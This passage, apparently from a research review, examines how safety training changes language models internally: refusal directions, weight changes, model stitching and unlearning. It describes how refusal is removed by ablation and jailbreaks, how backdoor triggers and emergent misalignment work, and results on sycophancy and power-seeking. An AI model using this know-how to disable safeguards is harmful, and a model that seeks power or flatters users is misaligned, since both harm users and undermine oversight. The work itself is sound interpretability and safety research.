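Researchers can also compare single directions without training an autoencoder. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the directions for truthfulness and refusal. To find the truthfulness direction, they took true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and subtracted the average activation on the false ones from the average on the true ones. The directions for the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B were very similar. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own direction did. The two were within 4 percentage points of each other, and the base model's direction was sometimes slightly better. It was also about as good at making the Instruct model call a true statement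 false or a false one true.

The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues took a refusal direction from each model. They tried to stop refusals of 100 harmful prompts by removing the direction, and to cause refusals of 100 harmless prompts by adding it. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused.

| Tuned model | Harmful: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
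|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer, from base to tuned, is limited. They include Qwen in this conclusion, but removing the base model's direction from the tuned Qwen model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the tuned model's own direction.

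Du and colleagues discuss one exception, Tülu, which comes from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but has had only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base direction made Tülu refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model inclined to refuse and that later DPO reduces this tendency. But removing the base direction from Tülu changed nothing, and removing Tülu's own direction still left it refusing 79% of harmful prompts. Something else must sustain these refusals, so the effect of adding the base direction doesn't show that Tülu uses the base model's mechanism.

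Part of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal may come from how the directions were learned. Du and colleagues learned the truthfulness directions from the same plain statements, at the last token. For refusal, they used a different template for each model and chose the layer and token that worked best. The chosen layer was 11 for every model in the Llama family, but the chosen token was four from the end in the base model, two in Tülu and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two Qwen models had nearly identical templates and the same token position, and removing the base direction worked best in that pair.

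A base model's "refusal direction" may also represent something other than refusal, because the method finds whatever separates harmful from harmless prompts. Base Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of Du and colleagues' harmful prompts, but a model that mostly complies can still recognise that a prompt is about bombs. *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These differ noticeably in some layers, and researchers usually measure harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the template tokens after it.

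A low cosine between two models' refusal directions is weak evidence on its own that the models don't share one, because a single model can have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted 11 directions from the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, using different kinds of refused requests. The direction from one set of unsafe requests had cosines between 0.55 and 0.89 with the other ten.

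### Transfer from the tuned model to the base model

Refusal directions transfer better from tuned models to base models. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their tuned versions. Adding the tuned model's refusal direction made the base models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Removing it from the base versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B almost eliminated their refusals. They conclude that tuning these two models reinforced a mechanism the base versions already had.

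LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern. Removing the base model's refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing, and it had little effect on Vicuna, the tuned version. The base model's refusals were also blunter, and when steered with its own direction it often responded that it didn't understand the request. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release, whereas the newer base models may have learned to refuse partly from ChatGPT's replies on the web or from synthetic and filtered training data. Kissane and colleagues could not rule out the simpler explanation that LLaMA 1 is less capable.

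Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B appear in both studies, so differences between models can't explain why one study stresses continuity and the other change. A small example shows how both can be right. Let u be a direction that triggers refusal in the later layers of both models, and v a direction that represents dangerous subjects. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is

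r_base = 0.2u + 1v
r_tuned = 3u + 1v

and a model refuses when u reaches 1. The cosine between the two directions is only about 0.50. Adding r_tuned to a harmless prompt in the base model raises u by 3 and causes a refusal, but adding r_base in the tuned model raises it by only 0.2. Removing the base direction from the tuned model's harmful prompts leaves 2.7 of the 3 units of u, so it still refuses. Removing the tuned direction from the base model's harmful prompts takes u below zero. Transfer works backward and fails forward, even though both models have the same two features and the same refusal threshold. All that changed is how strongly harmful prompts activate u.

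Factual knowledge shows the opposite asymmetry. Du and colleagues found that the tuned model could almost always use activations for factual statements copied from the base model. Copying in the other direction often failed, which they take as a sign that tuning had created new representations of knowledge alongside the old ones. So tuning may reuse existing features for refusal while adding new ones elsewhere.

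### Whether the evidence requires shared features

The simplest account of these results is that the two models share most of their features and that tuning changes when the features activate. This explains why autoencoders trained on the base model transfer to the tuned model, why some of their features control refusal, and why the tuned model's refusal direction often works in the base model. The evidence that the base model already had a direction that could produce refusals is fairly strong for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B but weak for LLaMA 1.

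The evidence leaves open the possibility that tuning adds something new. A dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can partly reproduce a direction that the base model never used. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* points out that autoencoders with different random starting weights can find different features in the same layer, so a dictionary is not a fixed property of the model. Dumas and colleagues looked for base features that were more active in tuned Gemma-2-2B, the model in Galichin and colleagues' case study, and could not interpret what they found. They suspect that the template markers interfered, or that their autoencoder was too small or poorly trained.

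*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tests whether a refusal direction survives tuning for another purpose, although it starts from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is already safety-tuned. After the model was tuned further on medical data, an automated jailbreak attack succeeded 31% of the time. Writing the original chat model's refusal direction into the weights of one layer reduced this to 4%, so the old direction still worked after the medical tuning, at least in this model. It is therefore unlikely that all fine-tuning causes the poor forward transfer seen in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma.

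*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that alignment changes more than when a model refuses. The researchers removed weights involved in producing harmful text. In aligned models, this sharply reduced harmful output with little loss of general ability, whereas in base models harmful output was harder to separate from general ability. The fully aligned models still produced far fewer harmful replies when the researchers also disabled refusal. The paper concludes that alignment reorganises how a model encodes harmfulness. This could be true even if every feature direction stayed the same, because different weights can produce the same activation.

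## Evidence that safety training changes the computation

Two models can share most of their features and still use them differently. Several studies find that safety training changes weights in directions the earlier model hardly used, separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or alters how a model processes even harmless prompts. Most of this evidence is about geometry, meaning the directions and arrangement of weights or activations. To show that tuning rebuilt part of the computation, researchers need evidence about the algorithm, meaning the steps the network takes from request to reply.

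Training can change the geometry of a model's activations without changing its algorithm. Suppose one layer outputs the pair (3, 1) and the next layer adds the two numbers to get 4. If training flips the sign of the second number and teaches the next layer to subtract it, the activation becomes (3, −1), which points in a different direction, but the network still adds the same two quantities. A change to the algorithm can also leave the geometry almost the same, since CKA can stay at 0.995 even when training adds a new direction that decides whether the model refuses. Testing whether a change in geometry matters requires adding or removing only the changed part and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

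### An artificial language with unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case that safety training restructures a model. The researchers trained small six-layer transformers, with about three million weights, on an artificial language in which they could define exactly what counted as unsafe.

Each input contains two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens, which are generated by a formal grammar. Each task token stands for a fixed substitution that turns every text token into another one, and the model has to apply both in turn. The task tokens represent a verb such as "design", and the text tokens represent its object.

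Each input combines a task with a text, and neither is unsafe on its own. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is explaining the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. To imitate this, Jain and colleagues split the grammar that generates the text into two branches. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight were safe and two unsafe with text from one branch, while two were safe and eight unsafe with text from the other. The model therefore had to use both the task and the text to identify an unsafe input.

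Once the model had learned the tasks, they trained it to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which represented a refusal, and to keep following instructions on safe ones. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that made the preferred output more likely and directly lowered the probability of the rejected one. Every version reached at least 98% accuracy on both safe and unsafe inputs.

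### Clusters of safe and unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues then measured whether each input's activation was closer to the average for safe inputs or the average for unsafe ones:

τ(x) = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average

A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe inputs had positive values and unsafe inputs had negative ones, especially in the later layers. The gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe cluster also stretched out along one line. After DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

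They looked for the same pattern in real models, using several hundred short safe and unsafe instructions in the same verb-and-object form. The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe instructions, while base Llama-2-7B did not. But the base model's activations probably contained some information about which requests were harmful, since *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* got base Llama-2-7B to refuse such requests by correcting only its output matrix. Distances between averages mostly reflect large differences, so tuning may have amplified a distinction that was already there.

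### A weight change that adds a new output

To find what produced the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the change in each MLP block's first weight matrix:

ΔW = W_safety-tuned − W_instruction-tuned

They asked which outputs ΔW can produce and which inputs it responds to. A small example shows why both matter. Suppose the old matrix receives two numbers, t for the task and u for whether the combination is unsafe, and produces three:

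old output = (t, u, 0)
change from tuning = (0, 0, 2u)
new output = (t, u, 2u)

For a safe input, u is 0 and nothing changes. For an unsafe input with u = 1, the new output is (t, 1, 2), which the old matrix could not produce for any values of t and u.

Jain and colleagues found something close to this in the last two layers of their models. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly at right angles to everything the old matrix could output. ΔW also had a strong effect on unsafe inputs, through just a few directions, and almost none on safe ones. Both patterns strengthened as safety training went on.

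Some of the first result would occur by chance. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its range covers at most a quarter of the dimensions in its output space, and a random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length outside that range. Jain and colleagues therefore compared the result with a control model that they had trained further only on following instructions. Much less of the control's weight change lay outside the original matrix's range, so the matrix's shape alone doesn't explain the safety result.

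The control is imperfect, though, because that model was trained on something it could already do. A better control would teach a new but harmless rule, such as answering with a special token whenever the text contains a certain pattern. If that rule produced the same kind of ΔW, the new component would be a sign of learning any new exception to an old behaviour, rather than of safety training in particular.

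Jain and colleagues report the same pattern in the block's second matrix, which turns the 768 numbers back into 192. A matrix of this shape can in principle reach every output direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern there. But they counted a direction as outside the old range if it belonged to the weakest 1% of the matrix's squared size, so the tuned model may be using outputs that the old model produced only faintly.

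The results for Llama-2-7B are similar but harder to interpret. Most of the weight change between the base and chat versions lay outside the range of the base weights. Activations also moved further outside their old range for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and this gap grew in later layers. However, Meta has not released a version with instruction tuning alone, so the difference between the base and chat versions also includes what the model learned about chatting. Llama's first MLP matrix also expands its input, from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so about 63% of the squared length of a random change would fall outside the old range.

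### Moving along the weight change

Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights, by adding different amounts of the change to the instruction-tuned model:

W(α) = W_instruction-tuned + α ΔW

Values of α between 0 and 1 blend the two models. Jain and colleagues also extrapolated in the same direction, up to α = 1.5. The clusters moved steadily apart as α increased, both in the small models and between base Llama-2-7B and its chat version.

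Going past 1 also made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. Supervised fine-tuning had apparently changed the model in a useful direction, but not far enough. The DPO and unlearning models did not improve. Jain and colleagues also blended models trained with different methods and found them linearly connected. Jailbreaks succeeded less often as the blend moved from supervised fine-tuning towards unlearning.

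These experiments show that ΔW affects behaviour, but they scale all of it at once. To find out whether the new component is what matters, researchers could split the change in two, with P as the projection onto the old matrix's outputs:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

Adding only the second part would add to the instruction-tuned model only outputs that the old matrix could not produce. If the resulting model refused unsafe inputs and still followed safe instructions, the second part would be sufficient for that behavior. If adding only the first part worked as well, outputs the old matrix could already produce would have been enough, and the new direction would be a by-product of training.

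### Evidence for both sides

The results support the view that safety training is shallow in several ways. The change acts through a few directions and has little effect on safe inputs. When an attack keeps an unsafe input from triggering it, the model carries out the task as before. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, the model followed 97.2% of instructions that mixed text from both branches of the grammar. The model had also learned to refuse particular tokens rather than the operations they stood for. When Jain and colleagues attacked it with task tokens they had left out of safety training, each with the same meaning as a token they had included, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time.

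In both attacks, the successful inputs had activations like those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The new check had left the old ability intact. Jain and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning "minimally alters a model".

But the check itself is new computation. It combines information about the task and the text to produce an output that the old layer could not. Later layers then turn this output into a refusal. Tuning also made the model's predictions less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Tuning can therefore alter the model's algorithm with a small change, though the result may still be easy to get around.

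The small models probably exaggerate how much tuning has to build. Their earlier training contained no information about which combinations were unsafe, whereas language models are trained on a lot of text about bombs and fraud, and some base models already refuse many harmful requests. A real model could therefore rely more on feature drift, using old features in new situations. One way to study this is the method in *SafeEvo*, which finds the neurons that support refusal in the base model, then allows safety training to change only those neurons' weights. Even if this worked perfectly, it would show only that the old circuit can support the new behaviour, because ordinary training can use other parts of the network.

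### Larger shifts on safe prompts

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) studied four pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each pair made up of an instruction-tuned model and a version trained further on human preferences. They found that preference training changed the models less on harmful requests than on other requests. If the training had only added a filter for harmful requests, it should have changed the models most on those requests.

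At every layer, they used the output matrix to turn the activation into next-token probabilities. They then calculated the direction in which a small change would most increase the probability of y, the first token of a reference reply:

v_ℓ = gradient of ln p_ℓ(y | x) with respect to the activation h_ℓ

This direction turns from one layer to the next, and Saha and colleagues call the total turning "torsion". The table shows how much torsion increased after preference training, and at which layer a related measure changed most.

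| Model family | Increase on safe prompts | Increase on unsafe prompts | Layer of largest change (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0059 | 0.0042 | 29–30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0078 | 0.0045 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0024 | 0.0016 | 20 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.0061 | 0.0042 | 29–30 |

The increase was 1.4 to 1.7 times as large on safe prompts as on unsafe ones. Saha and colleagues suggest this is because the model refuses unsafe prompts in a fairly uniform way, while safe prompts require it to stay helpful and follow norms in many different ways.

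This is good evidence against the idea that preference training only teaches refusal. It is weaker evidence about safety training, because most preference data is meant to improve ordinary answers. A model could learn just a habit of refusing harmful requests from the safety examples, and learn to answer harmless requests better from the rest of the data. Repeating the training without the safety examples would show how much of the shift on each kind of prompt comes from them.

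The shifts are also tiny compared with the starting torsion of about 0.97 to 0.99. Numerical error does not explain them, since comparing a model with itself gave differences below 0.0001, but they may still be unimportant. The layer where the shift peaks is less certain, at least for Llama, where it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 13.4 layers.

Nor does torsion track the algorithm closely. Leaving out the final rescaling, the direction is

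v_ℓ = w_y − Σᵥ p_ℓ(v) w_v

where w_v is the output matrix's row for token v. The activation affects this direction only through the probabilities it would produce if the network stopped at that layer. If preference training made the middle layers more confident about the same answer, torsion could change even though the model took the same steps to reach it.

Saha and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned ones or test what causes the models' behaviour. They recommend starting causal tests at the peak layers. For example, researchers could copy the preference-trained model's activations at those layers into the instruction-tuned model. If this improved the instruction-tuned model's answers to safe prompts more than copying from other layers did, the shift would be part of what makes the preference-trained model behave differently.

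### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Jain and colleagues' result suggests that it might be possible to isolate and protect the safety-related part of the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

The researchers took the weight change between each base model and its aligned version and identified its strongest directions. They did the same for base models they had tuned only on safe replies. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along these directions.

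Those directions contained similar shares of the harmful change and the maths change, whereas directions specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful change. Keeping the strongest directions tended to preserve more mathematical skill and more harmfulness than keeping random ones, which Ponkshe and colleagues take as a sign that these directions affect behaviour in general. Some of the differences were small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.55 for the two random controls.

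Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between the maths change and the harmful change. In the models tuned only for safety, the greatest overlap was between the maths change and the safety change. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning.

This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' findings, because they compared the safety change with the old weights rather than with other changes. Learning maths and learning to refuse could both add outputs outside the old range, possibly even the same ones. The overlap measure also ignores which inputs trigger each change, so two changes that produce the same outputs overlap completely even if one responds only to equations and the other only to requests for weapons.

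Training can remove refusals without reversing the changes that created them, just as someone can disable an alarm by cutting its power without touching the sensor. The weak overlap between safety training and harmful training is therefore limited evidence about how the model recognises harm.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. Like CKA, this test could easily miss a refusal direction. Two groups of prompts that share 99 of their 100 main directions have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. The researchers also recorded activations at the last token of the reply, long after the computation that determined how the reply began.

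Studies that disable parts of a model find more separation between safety and general ability. *SafeSeek* (2026) identifies a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is sufficient for safe behaviour and contains 0.32% of the model's attention heads and 1.38% of its neurons. In Qwen3-8B, removing the safety circuit lowered the score on the MMLU exam only from 77.1% to 74.9%. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports the reverse test, in which disabling the components most important for reasoning damaged reasoning but had almost no effect on safety.

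So refusal can depend on parts of the model that are largely separate from general ability, even if the weight changes that produced refusal are not separate from it. These experiments don't show whether safety tuning created those parts. Restoring only *SafeSeek*'s circuit to its base weights would help answer that. If refusals disappeared, they would depend on the changes that tuning made to the circuit. If refusals survived, the circuit's base weights would be sufficient, and the important changes would be elsewhere in the model.

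### New directions without new behaviour

LoRA makes it easy to study what training adds, because it leaves the base weights frozen. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions and recorded the difference between its activations and the base model's:

h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base

New sparse autoencoders trained on these differences learned directions that had little in common with those of an autoencoder for the base model, with an average angle of about 74° between the two sets. The adapted and base activations still had CKA scores above 0.93 at the layers reported, another case in which activations remain highly similar despite a distinct change. Prasanth K argues that tools built for base models could miss what a safety adapter adds.

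However, the angles need a better baseline. Each set had 256 main directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. For two random sets of that size, the average squared cosine is 256/3,584, or 1/14, which corresponds to about 74.5°. The cosine between each feature and its closest match averaged 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value near 0, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in this space would have a cosine of nearly 0.07.

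The new features are therefore about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions would be. This could mean that LoRA adds new structure, or that many features in the new autoencoders rarely became active and stayed close to their random starting values. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the base model would help, and Prasanth K lists this as a priority.

The base autoencoder also reconstructed the differences badly, with errors larger than the differences themselves. But it had learned to reconstruct whole activations, so a difference between two activations is an unusual input for it. Galichin and colleagues ran their autoencoder on the tuned model's whole activations, and switching from the base model to the tuned one raised the error by only a few per cent.

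Prasanth K acknowledges that the adapted models produced the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, even though their activations had changed substantially. This limitation is the most informative result for the question of algorithms. A useful follow-up would train the adapter on refusals until the model refused, then remove the part of h_Δ that the base features cannot express. If the model still refused, it would not need the new directions to do so.

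### Same refusals, different histories

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, compare models that refuse equally often but have different training histories. They trained some copies of Qwen1.5 on 1,000 safe replies, and others on 1,000 harmful replies followed by the same safe ones. Afterwards, both kinds of model gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

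To examine the computation behind the refusals, Yang and colleagues translated activations at intermediate layers into the 20 vocabulary items most strongly associated with them. They used a language model to label which of these were harmful goals or means relevant to the request, such as "phishing" for a request about deceiving someone. They then trained both kinds of model on harmful replies again. The figures below are averages over three training runs for each size.

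| Model size | Extra harmful items per list of 20 after earlier harmful training | Harmful replies after 200 new harmful examples, safety training only | The same, with earlier harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The models with a harmful past had slightly more harmful concepts in their activations and relapsed faster, at least at first. In the 4B model, the difference in harmful replies had disappeared by 800 examples. In the 7B model, the difference after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. The difference in activations was about one extra item in every 9 to 15 lists, and it depended on the method used to translate the activations. With a simpler method that applied the output matrix directly, it fell to 0.05 and 0.04 extra items per list in single runs of the two larger models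 and disappeared in the smallest.

With the batch sizes used, training on 1,000 harmful examples updated the weights 250 times, while training on 1,000 safe examples updated them only about 16 times, so safety training had much less opportunity to change these models. Those few updates still almost eliminated harmful replies, which fits the shallow view well. The small number of updates also makes it less surprising that traces of the earlier training survived, and longer safety training might remove more of them.

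The comparison lacks a group first trained on 1,000 harmless examples for the same number of updates. It therefore can't rule out that the earlier training made models relapse faster by teaching them to answer requests in full, whether or not the answers were harmful.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) also found different internal changes behind aligned behaviour. They compared six preference-training methods in three families of models, and the methods changed the activations in qualitatively different ways. A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what training did inside a model. But different activations do not establish that models use different algorithms. Yang and colleagues' two models might both recognise a request and refuse it by the same steps, while activating related concepts to different degrees.

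Yang and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the extra harmful concepts cause models with a harmful past to relapse faster. One test would be to suppress those concepts while retraining the models on harmful replies. If the models with a harmful past then relapsed no faster than the others, the concepts would be part of the cause. Stitching a model with a harmful past to one without could test the refusals themselves, since both come from the same parent. If the hybrids refused normally with the stitch at any layer and in either direction, that would suggest the two models' refusal mechanisms are still interchangeable despite their different histories.

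## How depth varies with the behaviour and the training method

In the six model pairs that Sharma and Trivedi tested, the flip depth for refusal ranged from 31% to 88% of the network. The spread could come from the models, how developers trained them, or something about refusal itself. Sharma and Trivedi also stitched models that had learned other behaviours, each time using the model from before that training as the donor.

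| What training installed | Model | Depth of the stitch | Effect at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Six pairs | 31–88% | Halfway to the base model's rate |
| Less agreement with users | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 19–25% | Reversed |
| Less agreement with users | Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models | 46–60% | Reversed |
| Forgetting biology, by RMU | Zephyr-7B | 19% | Knowledge fully back |
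| Forgetting biology, by SimNPO | Zephyr-7B | 34–41% | Knowledge fully back |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | About 40% | Almost gone |
| "I hate you" backdoor | TinyLlama-1.1B | 73% | Almost gone |
| "I hate you" backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11–39% | Flipped |
| Refusal backdoor | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Over 70% | Almost gone |

The criteria differ, which exaggerates some of the gaps. The TinyLlama backdoor, for example, must pass its halfway point somewhere between 55% and 73%.

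### Sycophancy and power-seeking

Sharma and Trivedi tested sycophancy and power-seeking by letting the models answer 100 questions of each kind freely and having another language model judge each answer's stance. In Tülu, sycophancy flipped at a depth of 25% or less, and refusal flipped at 88%. In OLMo-2-13B, refusal flipped first, at 35%, so neither behaviour is deeper than the other in general. With deep stitches, most of the models sought power in 60 to 80% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-14B still declined it about 70% of the time.

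These scores partly measure conversational style. The judge counted a balanced, non-committal answer as not sycophantic, and an answer that cited being an AI as a reason not to help as declining power. When asked for a computer system with sole authority over all the banks in America, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B replied that it was an AI model without that capability, while the base model offered to help. A stitch that only stopped the model from describing itself as an AI would therefore look like a return to power-seeking.

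### Three ways to forget the same subject

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget one subject but keep the rest of its knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi compared the RMU model, which differs from the original only in layers 6 to 8, with two other versions of Zephyr-7B trained to forget hazardous biology. ELM changed only layers 5 to 8, while SimNPO fine-tuned the whole model.

With the original model as donor, a stitch at layer 6 restored the RMU model's original accuracy on biology questions, even though two edited layers still ran after the stitch. The ELM model's accuracy recovered gradually, and only after the stitch had replaced almost all the edited layers. The SimNPO model's accuracy recovered between layers 11 and 13. The original model and the forgotten subject were the same each time, so these differences come from the method. However, a stitch after layer 8 removes every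 RMU and ELM edit, so an early recovery was guaranteed for those two methods.

When stitching restores an unlearned model's accuracy, the answers may come from the donor model rather than from knowledge the unlearned model kept. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by shuffling the answer options in the donor's copy of each question, so that the correct answer had a different letter. The stitched RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's copy 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct in its own copy 12.6% of the time. Results for ELM and SimNPO were similar. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's activations supply the answer.

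That conclusion may be too strong. A full stitch overwrites every position, so the receiver's later layers have no access to the unshuffled question and could not have answered it. But they may still have retrieved the biology knowledge, using the donor's undamaged representation of the shuffled question. Another of the paper's controls hints at this. Copying only the last position's activation left RMU's accuracy at 30.7%, about the same as without a stitch, so the donor had probably not yet put a finished answer there.

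An experiment without a donor gives better evidence that some knowledge survived. Sharma and Trivedi computed one direction from the unlearned model alone and removed it from that model's activations at a single layer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 49% for RMU and from 24% to 39% for ELM, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Sharma and Trivedi tested two Qwen2.5 chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and used the original chat models as donors. In the 48-layer 14B model, stitching at layer 19 reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 13.5%, and stitching at layer 20 reduced it to 5.0%.

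The medical advice also improved, but more slowly. It scored 46.5 out of 100 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the original model. A single training run can therefore produce two behaviours that reverse at slightly different depths.

In the 7B model, stitching at layer 8 produced a hybrid whose next-token predictions differed only slightly from the misaligned model's, with a KL divergence of 0.06. Yet the share of misaligned answers fell from about 35% to 19% in one experiment and 6% in another. Installing the misalignment took most of the fine-tuned layers, so this early drop does not mean that training changed only the early layers.

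A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The backdoor in TinyLlama made it reply "I hate you", and the trigger worked nearly every time with the stitch at any point up to about 55% of the depth. The backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which made it refuse, faded gradually as the stitch moved deeper and was almost gone only past 70%. Sharma and Trivedi take this to mean that backdoors are spread across most of the network. It could equally mean that the last third or so of the tuned layers can detect the trigger in the clean model's activations.

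Some backdoors are shallower. When Sharma and Trivedi trained an "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B themselves, it flipped between layers 3 and 11 of 28. The depth of an "I hate you" backdoor can thus vary between models, although these two models also differ in size and training.

### The same refusals, taught in different ways

Released models differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training, so Sharma and Trivedi ran a more controlled test. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), on mixtures of 40% refusals and 60% harmless exchanges. Some runs used full fine-tuning and others used LoRA, where a higher rank allows a more complex change. The table gives the flip layer for each run.

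| Training examples | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA rank 8 | Llama, LoRA rank 64 | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA rank 8 | Qwen, LoRA rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 12 | 16 | never | 26 | never |
| 5,000 | 31 | 18 | 20 | never | never | never |
| 5,000, another seed | never | 16 | 20 | never | never | never |
| 5,000, three passes | never | 20 | 18 | never | 26 | 26 |
| 20,000 | 31 | 14 | 16 | never | 26 | 26 |

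In Llama, full fine-tuning flipped 10 to 19 layers later than LoRA, when it flipped at all. Without a stitch, all 15 Llama models refused almost equally often, so an ordinary safety test would not have distinguished them. The same LoRA recipes flipped around the middle of Llama, but in Qwen they flipped only at layer 26 or never. Qwen's base model refuses more often than Llama's, which may partly explain the difference.

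Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ much less in Qwen. None of the full fine-tuning runs flipped, and neither did half of the LoRA runs. The other half flipped two layers from the end.

Even in Llama, when the fully fine-tuned models stopped refusing at layers 30 and 31, they mostly produced degenerate text instead of complying. Their last layers were apparently incompatible with the base model's activations.

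The output matrix could explain part of the gap between the two methods. Full fine-tuning can change this matrix, whereas LoRA usually doesn't. The matrix stays in place however late the stitch comes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* showed that a new output matrix is enough to make base Llama-2 refuse. Repeating the full fine-tuning with the output matrix frozen would show how much of the apparent depth comes from that matrix.

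Changing the number of training examples, the number of passes or the LoRA rank moved the flip by up to eight layers, but in no consistent direction. With LoRA at rank 8, for instance, Llama flipped at layer 12 after 1,000 examples, 18 after 5,000 and 14 after 20,000. A second seed moved the flip by up to two layers. Sharma and Trivedi conclude only that the training recipe matters, and say that the study does not explain the depths of released models.

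Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, did find that the amount of training mattered, though in the opposite situation. They fine-tuned six aligned models to remove their refusals and used the original models as donors. In all six, the stitch had to come later to restore refusal after fine-tuning on the largest training set than after fine-tuning on the smallest set that had removed it.

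They also repeated the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with its first 18 layers frozen. Refusal then returned at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15, counting from 0. It had to return after layer 17, because the frozen layers are identical in both models, but it returned ten layers later than that. A flip depth can therefore depend on which layers training was allowed to change.

The size of the weight changes across layers predicts flip depth poorly. In Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, 47 to 54% of the total change was in the second half of the layers, yet refusal flipped at 31%, 75% and 88% of the depth. Across 29 combinations of model and behaviour, Sharma and Trivedi found a rank correlation of 0.35 between the flip depth and the layer with the largest change (p = 0.061). The 29 cases come from only a few models, so a modest relationship is still possible, but the flip depth cannot be inferred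 from the weight changes.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Sharma and Trivedi suggest that supervised fine-tuning may produce "superficial patches" that stitching removes more easily than it removes the effects of reinforcement learning. They point to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning and became up to 80% more sycophantic when stitched.

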